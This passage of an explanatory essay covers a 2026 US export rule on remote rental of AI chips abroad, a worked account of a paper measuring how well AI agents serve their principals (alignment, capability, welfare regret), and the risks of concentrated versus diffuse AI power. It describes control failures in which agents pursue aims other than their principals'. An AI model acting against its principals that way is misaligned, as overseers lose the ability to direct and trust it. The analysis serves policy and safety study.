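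*BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch calculation that "significant" means more than the power of about 750 H100 chips. OpenAI was using about 2,300 times that much at the end of 2025. The limit applies to each data centre, or to several linked to work as one. In theory, a Chinese company could rent 700 chips in each of 100 unconnected centres, which would be more useful for answering customers' questions than for training one large model.

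Suppose a Chinese company wants to rent 10,000 H100s from a data centre in Malaysia. Many companies had understood the law to require only the owner's agreement, but the deal now also needs a licence from the US government. Washington can therefore prevent the deal but cannot bring it about, because a licence does not oblige the owner to rent out its chips.

The veto also covers chips that reached Malaysia before the rule existed. Owners who already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Part of the government's leverage over chips already in Malaysia therefore comes from its control over future exports. Owners have a strong reason to comply if they plan to buy Nvidia's next model, but less reason if they do not plan to expand or can switch to another country's chips. BIS also says it may impose import restrictions or other penalties on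 countries that tolerate evasion.

Epoch AI's ownership figures could not show the effect of the rule. Its 5 per cent figure for Chinese companies excludes chips they rent abroad, so they could lose most of that rented capacity without changing their measured share. The figure also excludes smuggled chips, another possible substitute. Epoch AI thinks smuggling may be significant but is unlikely to close the gap with the large American companies.

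The government's case rests mostly on what Chinese companies might do. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the rule's aim of stopping certain foreign actors from using American computing power "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". The licence requirement depends on where a company has its headquarters, so a company with a clean record faces the same requirement as one that works for the army. The government does consider intended use when it exempts ordinary commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers.

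Judging companies by what they could do is easier to defend here than in Anthropic's case, because a customer can put rented computing power to a new use overnight and the US government can't easily watch what happens inside a Malaysian data centre. But the rule also stops companies that would have done no harm.

The government's veto may be weaker than the rule suggests. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its export regulations. It had also supported a bill that would have expanded its authority, apparently because it believed it needed Congress to act. BIS now says its 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals. If a court disagreed, the owner and the Chinese company could again make the deal on their own.

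### Acting through AI agents

An operator with a million chips still depends on the AI agents running on them to get what it wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models this situation with several *principals*, each of whom has one agent acting on their behalf. It distinguishes failures of control, where an agent doesn't do what its principal wants, from failures of cooperation, where the agents work badly together. Either kind can result from poor alignment, meaning that preferences differ, or from poor capability, so the paper has four measures, one for each combination.

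| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual (control) | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's | How close the agent comes to its best reply to the others |
| Collective (cooperation) | How similar the players' preferences are to one another's | How close the agents come to the best joint result they could reach |

To calculate individual alignment, Sourbut and colleagues first shift and rescale both sets of rewards, so that only the preferences matter and not the units. Then

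individual alignment = 1 − ½ × distance between the rescaled rewards.

It is 1 if the agent and the principal have identical preferences and 0 if they have opposite ones. Holding the other agents' behaviour fixed,

individual capability = (what the agent gets − the worst it could get) / (the best it could get − the worst it could get).

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront, but loses 3 if both take the autobahn and 2 if both take the beachfront. The passengers' scores below are invented. Passenger 2 has the same scores as her car, but passenger 1 prefers the beachfront and scores 6 for it and 2 for the autobahn, before the same deductions.

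| Car 1 | Car 2 | Cars' scores | Cars' average | Passengers' scores | Passengers' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autobahn | autobahn | 3, 3 | 3 | −1, 3 | 1 |
| autobahn | beachfront | 6, 2 | 4 | 2, 2 | 2 |
| beachfront | autobahn | 2, 6 | 4 | 6, 6 | 6 |
| beachfront | beachfront | 0, 0 | 0 | 4, 0 | 2 |

Each car does better on the autobahn whatever the other does, so both take it. Both then have an individual capability of 1, and their average score is 3. If car 2 took the beachfront instead, its individual capability would fall to 0, but the average score would rise to 4. Making each agent better at pursuing its own goal can therefore make the group do worse.

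Car 1's alignment with its passenger is only 0.16, if all four outcomes count equally and the distance is the ordinary straight-line one. The passengers average 1, although they could have averaged 6. Sourbut and colleagues call this shortfall the principals' *welfare regret*, and prove results that relate it to their measures. A simpler bound shows how the parts combine. Let δ be the largest difference, in any outcome, between the passengers' average and the cars' average. Let κ be the amount by which the cars fall short of their own best average. Then

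passengers' regret ≤ 2δ + κ.

In the outcome that is best for the passengers, the cars' average is at most δ below the passengers'. The cars' best possible average is at least that high, and their actual average is κ below their best. The passengers' actual average is at most δ below the cars' actual average, so the passengers lose at most 2δ + κ. In the example, δ is 2 and κ is 1, so the bound is 5, which equals the passengers' actual loss.

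If passenger 1 had shared her car's preferences, δ would be 0 and the loss would be only 1, all of it due to poor cooperation. Even perfect cooperation would then give the passengers an average of 4, not the 6 they would get if each could have the autobahn to herself. The 2-point difference comes from a conflict between the passengers, which better cars can't remove. The original example has no such conflict, since both passengers can have their favourite outcome at once.

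A large share of computing power can overstate an operator's control if its agents have other aims, make mistakes, get in each other's way or work for someone else. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 about half of OpenAI's computing power went to running its products for around a billion users. OpenAI shapes how its models behave, but the users choose most of the tasks.

Sourbut and colleagues assume that each agent has exactly one principal. Claude had something closer to two at the Pentagon, because military users gave it tasks and Anthropic had trained it to refuse some of them. Refusing a task would lower Claude's alignment with the Pentagon but might not change its alignment with Anthropic. Anyone who claims that an AI system is "under control" therefore needs to specify who controls it.

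### A few holders or many

One strong argument for fearing concentration of power is that people could lose the ability to refuse. Stead and Hobbs warn of *human redundancy*, in which AI does the work of employees, soldiers and officials, who then lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. A general strike is a veto only while the economy needs the strikers, so people could lose this veto without any change in the law. The usual ways of recovering from bad rule might also fail. For example, a leader's death has often allowed a country to change course, but values built into AI systems could outlast the leader.

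This describes how power could become concentrated but not how likely that is, and today's figures are somewhat reassuring. If the five developers in the table above were the whole industry, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index of their computing power would be 0.22, barely above the 0.20 of an even split. None of them was far enough ahead to ignore the others. But the index measures concentration at one moment, and Stead and Hobbs are worried about a lead that reinforces itself. If AI speeds up AI research, a small advantage could grow quickly.

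Wide diffusion creates a different danger, because one reckless or hostile holder may be enough to cause a disaster. If each holder of a dangerous capability independently has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year, the chance that at least one will misuse it that year is about 5 per cent with five holders and 99 per cent with 500. National security officials reason in a similar way about foreign access. BIS (2026) says it wants to promote American technology abroad for legitimate commercial purposes while preventing those who threaten national security from exploiting it.

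The calculation assumes that any one holder can do the damage and that the others can't prevent it. This may be true of help with making a biological weapon. It is less true of hacking, where defenders can use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses first. It is not true of seizing a government, since hundreds of other well-equipped groups could resist. Diffusion therefore lets more agents cause certain disasters that others can't prevent, but makes it less likely that any of them can force everyone else to obey. It makes sense to restrict the capabilities that enable such disasters more tightly than the rest.

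A company can let millions of people use a model while training it to refuse a few requests. Anthropic, for instance, has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. But this requires the company to keep control of the model's training, and the D.C. Circuit treated that control as a national-security risk.
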